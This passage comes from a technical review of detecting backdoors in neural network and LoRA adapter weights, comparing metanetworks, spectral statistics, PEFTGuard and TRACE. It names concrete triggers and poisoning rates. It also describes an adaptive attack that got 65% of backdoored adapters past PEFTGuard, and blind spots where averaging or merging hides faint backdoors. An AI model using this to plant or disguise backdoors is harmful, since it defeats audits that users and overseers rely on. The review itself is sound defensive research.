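| Flat graph metanetwork with GRIT | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.578 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork with GRIT | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The flat metanetwork respects the symmetries of ResNet-18 and takes every connection as input. It detected the visible patch attack but missed the other two, and on Blended it flagged every network in the test set as backdoored. Merging the layers improved detection a lot, but only the version with GRIT did well on all three attacks. The plain hierarchical reader did worse than layer statistics on two of the three, and its BadNets score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.122).

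Layer statistics and the best hierarchical reader have almost equal AUROC, but they differ more at the thresholds where they raise alarms. On BadNets, StatNN caught 77.5% of the backdoored networks, and its other scores imply that it flagged about 0.9% of the clean ones. On the imaginary hub with 10 backdoored models in 1,000, that would give about 8 true alarms and 9 false ones. The hierarchical reader with GRIT caught 99.2% with almost no false alarms. These results support using a structured reader here, if it is well chosen.

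The test set is too small for the last decimal place to mean much. The flat reader flagged every network on Blended and was right 9.2% of the time, so about 9% of the test networks had a backdoor. Since the test set includes 240 clean training runs, it has roughly two dozen backdoored ones.

### Why simple statistics do so well

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that StatNN overfits less when training data is scarce. If the 200 networks for each attack were divided like the rest of the zoo, about 140 would have been available for training, which is few for a neural network that reads 11 million weights. Their tests on predicting robustness to corrupted images fit this explanation. With a tenth of the training checkpoints, StatNN's rank agreement with the true values was 0.847 and the flat metanetwork's was 0.808. With all of them, StatNN's was 0.864 and the flat metanetwork's was 0.867.

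Scarce data cannot fully explain the flat metanetwork's weaker results on Blended and WaNet. It did well on BadNets with the same number of examples, and the previous section showed that it beat StatNN at predicting accuracy even when both had little data. Something about these two attacks must also make them harder for it to learn.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' explanation is that the traces of these attacks involve interactions between distant layers, which a flat reader struggles to capture. They point out that adding GRIT to the flat reader did not help, so a more powerful network is not enough without the hierarchy. The comparison is slightly uneven because the flat version lacked the extra position information that helps GRIT relate distant nodes in the hierarchical version.

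Another of their results casts some doubt on this explanation. In a four-way test, readers had to classify each network as clean or name the attack. The flat metanetwork correctly classified an average of 78.3% of the networks in each class. If it could not detect Blended and WaNet, it would have scored zero on those two classes, and the average could not have exceeded 50%. The design can evidently detect traces of these attacks when it trains on all the attacks together, so its collapse in the separate tests looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what it can detect. Its accuracy on WaNet also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 50.3% and a standard deviation of 36.8 points.

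The simplest explanation for why layer statistics work is that these backdoors shift the distribution of weights within a layer. StatNN and the sorted linear classifier both discard information about which neurons each weight connects, yet both detect backdoors in networks initialised with different random weights.

Reese and colleagues describe a likely mechanism, found by a team from the University of California San Diego. In many image networks, the features that reach the final layer are never negative. If a trigger has to send any image to one target class, the network must assign a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. Training does this by building up positive weights in the target's row of the final matrix. The team's detector adds up each row and runs a standard statistical test for a single outlier. All three ResNet-18 attacks have one target class, so they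 may well produce an unusual row, which would affect the final layer's statistics. The extra training images labelled with the target class, discussed in the previous section, could have a similar effect without any trigger, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored ResNets from round 11 had larger weights overall, which might be expected because a backdoored network must react strongly to a small trigger. The overall weight sizes of the clean and backdoored groups overlapped so much that no threshold did better than chance. But a random forest that received the size of every weight tensor separately was right 64% of the time, because the information was in the pattern across layers. This may be part of the reason SRI's histogram reader, which could not tell one layer from another, scored only 0.68 in the same round.

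Kalogeropoulos and colleagues removed the neuron-level round from a hierarchical reader, so that it saw only summaries of each layer and the connections between layers. It still predicted accuracy as well as the full version, with a rank agreement of 0.898 against 0.893. Repeating the experiment on backdoors could show how much the wiring matters there, but they did not do this. If removing the round did not lower the backdoor score either, it would mean that the best reader's advantage comes from comparing layers and depends little on individual neurons.

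On present evidence, a layer-level shift best explains why simple statistics succeed on small image classifiers, and scarce training data probably makes symmetry-aware networks look worse than they are. For the first premise, this means that a detector must ignore neuron order when models start from different random initialisations, but a simple way of doing so is often enough.

### The tests that involved language models

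No test in this section gave a symmetry-aware network the raw weights of a language model. SRI's entry in round 9 used histograms, and the ResNet-18 experiment involved image models.

The good results on text come from round 15, where the linear method scored 0.97 and ICSI's statistics scored 0.95. The models in that round answer questions about a passage. Their files average about 570 MB, or roughly 140 million parameters at four bytes each, about a fiftieth as many as OLMo-2-7B has. Round 9 used RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Electra, older transformers that label text or pick out parts of it but do not write replies.

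TrojAI held two detection rounds with large language models. The April 2024 round had 12 training models and 12 test models, too few for the programme's staff to analyse. The October 2024 round had 11 training models and 136 test models. Every detector submitted had an AUROC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 from assigning every model a 50% probability, so they often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. Reese and colleagues do not break these results down by method, so they don't show how weight readers in particular performed.

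These models were fine-tuned from existing ones, which should have made weight analysis easier. But there were only 11 examples, and the linear method needs about 50, so the failure may be due more to the shortage of examples than to the size of the models.

Backdoors may also be inherently harder to detect in large models. When ICSI kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection got worse as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs bigger, more noticeable changes. They warn that a larger network also produces more features, so the detector needs more models to train on. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in round 9. On question answering, the hardest task, their classifier did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa.

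The final-layer mark that reveals an image backdoor may not appear in a language model either. An image classifier might have ten output classes, and the backdoor assigns every image containing the trigger to one of them. The language model in the Beech trial has an output layer with a row for every token in a large vocabulary. Its backdoor changes one part of a web address in one kind of request, so it can work without making any token a likely output for every request.

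## Fitting a language model into a weight reader

Nobody has yet run a graph metanetwork on a full-size language model, and the first reason is memory. The metanetwork stores a list of features for every weight in the model it reads, so its working data is many times larger than the model itself. The third premise, that a weight reader can process a full-size model, depends on how much designers can reduce this memory use and what they lose by doing so.

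### What a flat reader costs

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues derive the cost for a plain target with L layers of d neurons each. Its parameter graph has about Ld nodes. Each neuron connects to all d neurons of the next layer, so the graph has about Ld² edges, one per weight. A flat reader runs K rounds of message passing on this graph and gives each edge w features. In training it must keep the features from every round, because the training algorithm works back through them afterwards. The memory is therefore

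L d² × K × w, written O(L d² K w).

The small neural networks that update each edge multiply its features by matrices of about w × w, so the time grows as O(L d² K w²).

Since Ld² is the number of weights, the reader stores about Kw numbers per weight. For a 7-billion-parameter language model and a modest reader with 16 features per weight, at two bytes per number, one round's edge features alone take up 7 billion × 16 × 2 bytes = 224 GB, while the model itself takes up 14 GB. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used GPUs with 64 GB of memory.

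Actual memory use is higher, because training also has to keep the intermediate values from the networks that update the edges. In their tests on a vision transformer with 21.7 million parameters, a flat reader had 52 features per weight, or about 2 GB for one round, but a training step used 51.8 GiB. A second round did not fit. On larger transformers, the one-round reader ran out of memory beyond 22 million parameters in training and beyond 38 million in prediction. Memory grew in proportion to the size of the target. If that continued to 7 billion parameters, a training step would need about 18 TB, or 280 of their GPUs.

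Using a trained reader takes less memory than training one, because the reader can discard each round's features once it has computed the next round's. Extra rounds therefore add little to peak memory. On ResNet-18, a flat reader needed 3.5 GiB for a prediction whether it had two rounds or eight.

### Merging neurons into heads and layers

The hierarchical graph metanetwork of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues does most of its work on a much smaller graph. For a transformer, it proceeds as follows:

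1. Run one round of message passing on the full parameter graph, so that the features of each neuron and weight reflect their immediate surroundings.
2. Merge the neurons of each attention head, and of each layer outside attention, into single nodes. A small network computes each new node's features from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the old ones. All the edges between two groups become one edge in the same way.
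3. Run more rounds on this graph of heads, then merge the heads of each layer.
4. Run the remaining rounds on the graph of layers, and make the prediction from the result.

A ResNet has no heads, but its layers come in blocks, which the reader can merge in a further step. The architecture determines the groups, so the reader doesn't have to learn them. Neuron order stops mattering at step 2 because the three statistics don't depend on it.

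The small network from the earlier sections has 5 nodes and 6 edges. After one round, its hidden neurons held the values 8 and 4, and the four edges into them held 10, 12, 8 and 5. Merging replaces the hidden neurons with one node (mean 6, maximum 8) and those four edges with one edge (mean 8.75, maximum 12). The merged graph has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

On real networks, the reduction is enormous.

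| Graph | ResNet-18 (11.2M parameters) | Small digit transformer (about 20,000) | Vision transformer (21.7M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and weights | 10,125 nodes, 1,405,184 edges | 619 nodes, 16,896 edges | 46,951 nodes, 19,817,472 edges |
| Heads | – | 23 nodes, 28 edges | 208 nodes, 363 edges |
| Layers | 43 nodes, 50 edges | 19 nodes, 20 edges | 88 nodes, 123 edges |
| Blocks | 10 nodes, 9 edges | – | – |

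With k₁ rounds on the full graph and k₂ on the graph of layers, the memory becomes O(L d² (k₁ + 1) w₁ + L k₂ w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the numbers of features at the two levels and the 1 accounts for the merging step. Only the first term contains d², so extra rounds on the graph of layers use almost no additional memory. On ResNet-18, training memory hardly changed up to 17 rounds in total, while the flat reader ran out of memory after three.

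But merging doesn't reduce the first term. The single round on the full graph would still take 224 GB in the example above, so merging allows a deeper reader but not a much larger target. The three-level reader ran out of memory beyond 29 million parameters in training and 60 million in prediction.

Using less memory in the first round helps more. The row-and-column layer described earlier applies most of its learned matrices to the means of rows and columns, and only one to each individual weight. It cut the memory needed for a training step on the 21.7-million-parameter transformer to 13.2 GiB, and the reader that used it was the only one to process an 86-million-parameter transformer on one GPU.

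Extrapolating linearly to 7 billion parameters gives about 4.6 TB of memory, or some 70 GPUs, and three minutes of GPU time per training step. A hundred passes over 1,000 such models would take about 210 GPU-days. This estimate excludes the time spent moving data between GPUs and the work of making the 1,000 models. Even so, a large laboratory could probably train such a reader if it had a good reason to.

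### Accuracy prediction with and without merging

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared how well the readers predict networks' accuracy. The scores measure how closely the ranking by predicted accuracy matches the ranking by true accuracy. All the networks in a column have the same architecture, so the table doesn't show how well the readers handle unfamiliar architectures.

| Reader | ResNet-18, a tenth of the training data | ResNet-18, all the data | Vision transformer (21.7M) |
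|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.877 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.804 |
| Two levels | 0.846 | 0.902 | 0.862 |
| Three levels | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| Three levels, row-and-column first round | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.929 |
| Three levels, no round on the full graph | 0.851 | 0.898 | – |

Merging made no real difference on ResNet-18 when data was plentiful, but it helped a lot when data was scarce. It also helped a lot on the vision transformer, where the flat reader had room for only one round and did worse than layer statistics.

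The three-level reader in the last column had about 7.5 times as many parameters as the flat one and used a graph transformer on the layer graph. To control for both differences, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained a version with the same number of parameters as the flat reader and ordinary message passing at every level. It scored 0.936 in a single training run, so neither the extra parameters nor the graph transformer explains the advantage.

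A more likely explanation is that the three-level reader has a shorter route between distant layers. On the small digit transformers, the flat reader with eight rounds almost matched the three-level reader's 0.919, but it took 8.1 hours to train, compared with 3.5 for the three-level reader. The flat reader can't catch up this way on larger targets because the extra rounds don't fit.

### Could merging hide a backdoor?

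The last row of the table shows that the reader without a neuron-level round, described in the previous section, does as well as the full version. This should worry an auditor, because it means a good accuracy score can't show that detail about single neurons survives merging.

A backdoor may depend on that detail. Suppose that a layer has 11,008 neurons, as in OLMo-2-7B, and that the first round gives each neuron a value which in a clean model has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest value in the layer will usually be about 3.9. If five backdoor neurons have the value 10, the mean rises by only 0.005, which is less than it varies by chance, but the maximum rises to 10 and reveals them. If the five have the value 3, the maximum does not change, and the changes in the mean and standard deviation are too small to notice. So the reader can find the backdoor only if its first round has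 learned to give such neurons extreme values.

The best hierarchical reader detected backdoors in ResNet-18 almost perfectly, but layer statistics did almost as well, which suggests that the traces were spread across whole layers. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the reader could detect a backdoor confined to a few neurons. Those attacks also poisoned at least 5% of the training images, and the poisoned share of a large language model's data can be far smaller. A proper test, which Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did not run, would confine the same backdoor to fewer and fewer neurons and record when each reader stops detecting it.

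Their design for editing networks offers a possible remedy. When the reader changes individual weights, it copies the features of each merged node back to the neurons it came from and joins them to the features those neurons had before merging. They point out that without this step, every neuron in a layer would get the same features. A detector could use the same arrangement to give each neuron its own suspicion score, informed by the rest of the network. The work on the small graph added little to the running time, with an edit of ResNet-18 taking 60 milliseconds, against 58 for a flat reader with the same number of rounds on the full graph. The detector would still need enough memory for the full graph.

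### Cutting the weights into tokens

Another approach treats the checkpoint as a long sequence instead of a graph. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) introduced one such reader, SANE. It cuts each row of a weight matrix into pieces of fixed length, called tokens, and pads the last piece with zeros. Each token comes with its position in the whole sequence, its layer and its position within that layer. A transformer reads a window of consecutive tokens and compresses each into a shorter vector, and a second transformer tries to rebuild the original weights from these vectors. Memory use depends on the length of the window, so the target model can be any size.

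SANE makes predictions about a whole network by averaging the vectors of all the network's tokens, about 50,000 for ResNet-18, and passing the result to a linear model. On ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, SANE predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.795, and layer statistics reached 0.802. On much smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, layer statistics were clearly better, with an R² of 0.965 against SANE's 0.885. SANE did worse still in the tests of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, where its rank agreement on ResNet-18 was 0.633 with all their training data. They attribute this mainly to their training set being about a fifth the size of the original one.

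SANE handles neuron order by aligning every network to one reference model, which is simplest when they all have the same architecture. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) extends SANE to collections that mix sizes and architectures. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025), Falk, Schürholt and colleagues trained a version of SANE on 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face. The models had up to 1.3 billion parameters each and 171 billion in total. Training the larger of two readers took about 198 hours on a single GPU. Falk and colleagues did not correct for neuron order, because many of the models had little documentation.

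This breadth made the new reader less accurate. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.694, while readers trained on purpose-built zoos scored about 0.92. The gap was only about 0.05 on two other image sets. These tests used networks of about 12 million parameters, so they don't measure how well the reader can judge a model with a billion.

The averaging is a bigger concern for an auditor. At the 230 numbers per token that Falk and colleagues use, OLMo-2-7B would become about 32 million tokens, or 62,000 windows. A backdoor that altered 1,000 of those tokens would affect 0.003% of the average. Training also does little to make the reader record such a change, because it rewards rebuilding the bulk of the weights correctly. Replacing the average with a step that detects unusual tokens might help, and Schürholt and colleagues note that other ways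 of combining the vectors are possible.

### Sampling connections

A graph reader can also save memory by skipping most of the messages. In *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024) built a graph metanetwork that speeds up training by predicting a network's future weights from five recent snapshots. They trained it on small networks, the largest with 1.6 million parameters, and applied it to a Llama 3-style language model with 111.5 million parameters.

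At that size, the reader passed messages along a random 5% of the edges. It still used 77 GB of memory and took 13 seconds per prediction. With its predictions, the language model reached its target quality in about 30% fewer training steps. Knyazev and colleagues add that processing a fraction of the parameters at a time would save memory but take longer.

Sampling suits forecasting weights because each neuron averages its incoming messages, and a random 5% of a large set usually has about the same average as the whole. It suits an audit less well because the sample can miss the connections that matter. If a backdoor depends on ten particular connections, there is a 60% chance that none is in the sample. The auditor could repeat the reading with new samples, but covering most of the connections would take dozens of runs. The reader also has not been used to judge what a network does, so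 its success at 111.5 million parameters is evidence about memory requirements rather than auditing ability.

### Learned probe inputs

Probing avoids the problem of size almost entirely. The reader learns a fixed set of inputs, called probes, feeds them to the target and bases its prediction on the outputs, so anyone who can run a 7-billion-parameter model can probe it. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues distinguish methods that probe the whole network, such as Kahana and colleagues' (2025), from Horwitz and colleagues' method, which probes a single layer.

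Probing the whole network is a form of testing, though, so like other tests it reveals a backdoor only if a probe comes close enough to the trigger. Learning the probes from other backdoored models may help when the triggers are similar.

Probing a single matrix is harder to classify. Multiplying a matrix W by a probe x gives a weighted sum of W's columns, which is arithmetic on the weights. The difficulty is choosing x. Suppose the backdoor adds baᵀ to W, where a and b are vectors, so that the layer adds a multiple of b to its output when its input points along a. The backdoor then changes Wx by b multiplied by aᵀx, which is zero if x is at right angles to a. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between a and a random unit-length probe is only 1/64 of a's length.

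### The distance to deployed models

The next table compares OLMo-2-7B with the largest target that each kind of reader has processed. The flat metanetwork processed a target with 86 million parameters only after Kalogeropoulos and colleagues reduced the number of features per weight.

| Reader | Largest target read | How many times larger OLMo-2-7B is | Largest target in a backdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|
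| Flat graph metanetwork | 86 million | 85 | 11.2 million |
| Hierarchical graph metanetwork | 86 million | 85 | 11.2 million |
| Graph metanetwork with sampled edges | 111.5 million | 65 | None |
| Weight tokens (SANE and its successors) | 1.3 billion | 5.6 | None |

OLMo-2-7B is small by current standards. The models in AuditBench have 70 billion parameters, over 800 times as many as the largest target of the hierarchical reader. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more work before it can handle billions of parameters, and Han and colleagues list scaling to large models as an open question in their survey.

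The third premise therefore fails for today's graph metanetworks, and it holds for token readers only in the sense that the weights fit. Layer statistics avoid this problem because computing them takes little more than one pass through the file. An auditor who has the base model can also shrink the task by reading only the update, which may be thousands of times smaller than the model.

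## Reading the update instead of the whole model

An auditor who trusts the base model can read only the update, which saves the most memory when the update is a LoRA adapter. In OLMo-2-7B, a rank-16 adapter for one attention matrix has 131,072 numbers. Adapters for all four attention matrices in each of the 32 layers have 16.8 million numbers in total, as many as a single full attention matrix. A reader that kept 16 features per number would need about 0.5 GB to store those features, compared with 224 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model read in full.

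Size therefore doesn't prevent networks from reading adapters. An update from full fine-tuning is as large as the model itself, so the networks that read these updates compute only a few quantities from each matrix.

### Two ways to read an adapter's factors

GL-net, the equivariant reader built by Putterman and colleagues, produces the same final output for the equivalent factor pairs (B, A) and (BR, R⁻¹A), where R is any invertible matrix. Each layer multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ. R acts on the other side of each factor, so replacing (B, A) with (BR, R⁻¹A) changes the layer's output from (ΦB, AΨ) to (ΦBR, R⁻¹AΨ), as equivariance requires. Putterman and colleagues prove that every linear equivariant layer has this form.

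Because applying a nonlinear function to each entry would break the symmetry, GL-net scales each row of B by a number computed from the sum of the matching row of BA, a sum that does not depend on R. It scales the columns of A in the same way. Its last step multiplies the two factors, so R cancels. By then the learned matrices have shrunk the outer dimensions to about 32, so the product has only 1,024 entries, which are the input to an ordinary network. Putterman and colleagues often found that one linear layer was enough, in which case GL-net is a learned 1,024-number summary of each update.

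*W2T*, by Han and colleagues, removes the ambiguity before the reader sees the adapter:

1. Factor B into Q_B T_B and the transpose of A into Q_A T_A. The columns of each Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each T is a small r × r matrix.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = T_B T_Aᵀ.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of M, and use Q_B and Q_A to carry its directions back to full size.

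The result is the update written as a sum of components σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. When the input points along v_k, the component adds a multiple of u_k to the layer's output, with σ_k setting the strength. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, so the program never has to form the full product. Every factorisation of an update gives the same components, apart from the signs of u_k and v_k, unless two singular values are equal. *W2T* fixes the signs by a convention and turns each component into a token. One transformer combines the tokens within each matrix, and a second combines the results across matrices.

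The table shows Han and colleagues' results on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and for an image generator. The last row shows how well a reader finds other adapters trained for the same task.

| Task | Ordinary network on raw factors | GL-net | *W2T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on science questions (correlation) | 0.719 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Facial attributes in the training images (AUROC) | 0.516 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
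| Bird attributes in the training images (AUROC) | 0.478 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
| Finding similar adapters (1 is perfect) | 0.278 | 0.440 | 0.657 |

Both readers predict performance well. They are less reliable at identifying what an adapter learned, and on school mathematics *W2T* found similar adapters less well than a plain comparison of the raw factors (0.250 against 0.334). None of these tasks involves a backdoor. *W2T* might also have trouble detecting a faint backdoor, because it weights the tokens of each matrix by their singular values. A component whose singular value is 2% of the total gets 2% of the weight, though the first transformer may already have copied its information into other tokens.

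### Five statistics and a logistic regression

The spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues starts from the same small matrix M but discards the directions. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, the 21st, it computes five numbers:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries
- the concentration, which is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values
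- the entropy, −Σ π_k log π_k, where π_k is the share of σ_k in that sum; it is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far from the rest.

For a small example, let B have the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), and let A have the rows (2, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Their product BA has the rows (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The columns of B are at right angles, and so are the rows of A, so each singular value is the length of a column of B times the length of the matching row of A, which gives √2 × √8 = 4 and √2 × √2 = 2. The second column of the table shows the effect of changing the first row of A to (3, 3, 0), which strengthens one direction. The third shows the effect of doubling the whole update.

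| Statistic | Original | One direction strengthened | Whole update doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.47 | 6.32 | 8.94 |
| Concentration | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Kurtosis | 2.32 | 1.83 | 2.32 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to produce the pattern in the second column, because it ties a simple trigger to a simple response. A higher learning rate might produce something closer to the pattern in the third column, where only the first two statistics change.

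The detector computes 20 numbers per adapter from four matrices, standardises them and fits a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The clean ones learned eight ordinary tasks. The poisoned ones respond to the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data was poisoned. On 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters, the detector made no mistakes for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B or Gemma-2-2B.

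That result required training a separate detector for each model family. The most useful statistic was kurtosis on Llama, concentration on Qwen and entropy on Gemma. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters from all three families and found that an adapter's statistics depended more on its base model than on whether it was poisoned.

### PEFTGuard

PEFTGuard, the detector that Sun and colleagues released with PADBench, instead multiplies out the query and value updates in every layer and stacks the products like the colour channels of an image. For Llama-2-7B, the stack has 1.07 billion numbers, eight times as many as a rank-256 adapter, but multiplying out the updates cancels R and gives adapters of every rank the same shape. A convolutional layer then shrinks the stack, and a small network classifies it.

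PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98% and 100% on every dataset and attack in PADBench, as long as it had trained on adapters with the same attack. It did equally well on seven base models of up to 13 billion parameters, though a model with different matrix sizes needs a new classifier. In one test, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. Replacing the convolutional layer with simple averaging reduced accuracy from 98% to 50%.

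A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate at every other rank from 8 to 2,048. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on three variants of the method. On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its AUROC was 0.000 in all three training runs, meaning it rated every backdoored adapter as less likely to be backdoored than every clean one. Transfer to unfamiliar attacks was also mostly poor.

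Sun and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disguise a finished adapter. Adding random noise to the weights never got a backdoored adapter past PEFTGuard, even when the noise was strong enough to damage the adapter. They then gave the attacker a second copy of the detector, trained on the same data, and let the attacker adjust the adapter's weights to lower that copy's score. A moderate adjustment got 65% of the backdoored adapters past PEFTGuard. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed at 97.1%, and the backdoor's average success rate fell from almost 100% to 79%.

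Sun and colleagues conclude that attackers must give up a lot to evade detection. But many attackers would accept a backdoor that works four times out of five if the adapter is otherwise as good as before.

### Norms alone

Detection can be even simpler. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters that make Qwen 2.5 1.5B classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. The poisoned adapters classify any prompt that begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless. Adding about 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made this trigger phrase work every time.

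The detector computes the Frobenius norm of each of the adapter's 196 updates, adjusts it for the size of the matrix, and takes the standard deviation of the 196 results. This standard deviation separated all 30 poisoned adapters from all 4 clean ones. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119.

This separation is unlikely to be luck. If the labels were random, a given statistic would put all 30 poisoned adapters above all 4 clean ones once in 46,376 tries, and Lelle tried only 19 statistics. The threshold is much less certain because it is the highest of only four clean values. A fifth clean adapter made in the same way would have a one in five chance of exceeding it.

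On Qwen 2.5 7B, the same statistic scored only 0.645, and none of the statistics Lelle tried there reached 0.70. The score was low because the statistic depended more on an adapter's random seed than on whether the adapter was poisoned. Poisoning shifted it by about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations at 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model, where 10 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 85%, compared with 1.7% in the smaller one.

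### What a perfect score measures

Two of these detectors score perfectly on similar adapters, but their results conflict on what a backdoor looks like. The table gives the AUROC of individual statistics, each matched with its nearest equivalent in the other study.

| Single statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, three families | Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the attention updates | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |
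| Concentration in the largest singular value | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 |

The size of the update was the weakest clue for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues but among the strongest for Lelle, who rejects the idea that the backdoor shows up as a dominant direction. If both detectors had picked up a general mark of backdoors, their results should agree more closely. More likely, each picked up the effect of poisoned data under one particular training recipe.

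The adapters that Lelle trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples followed the trigger in at most 1.7% of tests, no more often than a clean adapter. Yet all three scored higher on the statistic than any clean adapter, and the one with 10 examples scored above the average for adapters with 20, whose backdoors usually worked. The statistic can therefore detect poisoned training that left no working backdoor. That might be useful to an auditor, but the statistic could also flag an adapter whose training data merely contained some mislabelled examples.

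Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for the payload word in the strongest direction of a Llama update. With 5% poisoning, the word ranked 4.75 on average among the words that direction promotes. With 1%, it was usually absent from the top 20. The detector still caught every adapter in their test set at both levels, so it probably did not detect the lightly poisoned ones through a dominant direction that promotes the payload word. PEFTGuard's reversed ranking on AdaLoRA is also hard to explain if the classifier had learned what backdoors have in common.

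A few controls could show whether a detector is responding to a backdoor or to the data used to train it in. The most direct is an adapter trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares ways to find backdoors in fine-tuned models, trains such a control for each of its backdoors. If the control scores as high as the backdoored adapter, the detector is responding to a repeated phrase. Another control would keep the wrong answers but spread them over prompts with no common trigger, to test whether contradictory data is enough to raise the score.

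Clean adapters should also cover the seeds, learning rates and ranks that an auditor will meet. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. PADBench lacks clean adapters with a narrow rule that a customer asked for, and Bulut knows of no weight-based detector whose clean models include one. Bulut considers the closest examples to be the spurious triggers in TrojAI, which have no effect, and the refusal-trained models in a recent study of full and partial fine-tuning.

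### A matched test on harmful training

That study is by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. They looked for a broader change than a backdoor: training that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Their method, TRACE, compares an unknown update with updates of known kinds from the same base model:

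1. Train reference models on harmful requests with compliant answers, on harmful requests with refusals, and on ordinary tasks.
2. Average the updates in each group. Call the average for compliance μ_C, and let μ_N be the midpoint of the other two averages.
3. Find the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that make γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N as close as possible to the unknown update.
4. Use γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N) as the score. If the fit gives 3 and 1, for example, the score is 0.75.

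The fit needs only inner products between updates. For two adapters, the inner product is the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), which is a product of two r × r matrices when both adapters have rank r. TRACE therefore works on large models, and Bao and colleagues tested it on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Four to eight reference models of each kind worked nearly as well as 16.

Bao and colleagues trained 190 models from each of four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the share of harmful data from 0% to 100%. TRACE's scores ranked the models by that share almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.986 or more. A larger share also means more harmful prompts, so they also trained matched pairs. Both models in a pair saw the same prompts in the same order, with the same seed and settings, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE separated them with an AUROC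 of 0.988. The prompts and training settings can't explain this difference, which makes it the best-controlled result in this section.

Simpler statistics did much worse on the matched pairs. The norm of the update scored 0.744 and spectral statistics scored 0.681. *Watch the Weights* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan, uses the top singular vectors of a weight difference to monitor what a fine-tuned model has newly learned. A score adapted from it reached only 0.566. The task differs from finding backdoors, but these figures suggest that the size and spectrum of an update reveal little about what a model learned when everything else is equal.

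TRACE's scores also kept their order for fully fine-tuned models, even when the references were adapters. In that case, the correlation between the score and the share of harmful data ranged from 0.916 to 0.991.

TRACE did badly on backdoors. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when the prompt contained "SolidGoldMagikarp". With its original references, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232 on these models, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding 24 backdoored references per base model, made from the same dataset, raised the AUROC to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen.

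Bao and colleagues also tried their own adaptation of PEFTGuard for backdoors, which scored 0.565. Sun and colleagues had reported a perfect score on adapters trained on the same dataset with the same trigger. The gap may partly reflect how Bao and colleagues trained the classifier, but a detector that recognised the backdoor should still have scored higher on a new set of adapters.

### Reading the trigger from a full fine-tune

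Most of these readers return a flag or a score. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover part of the trigger itself. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method tests every token in the vocabulary:

1. Run the trusted base model to find x, the vector that the token brings to each layer, averaged over five neutral openings such as "In the year".
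2. Multiply x by the weight difference ΔW and take the length of the result, ‖ΔWx‖. Average this over the matrices that take x as their input, separately for attention and the MLP.
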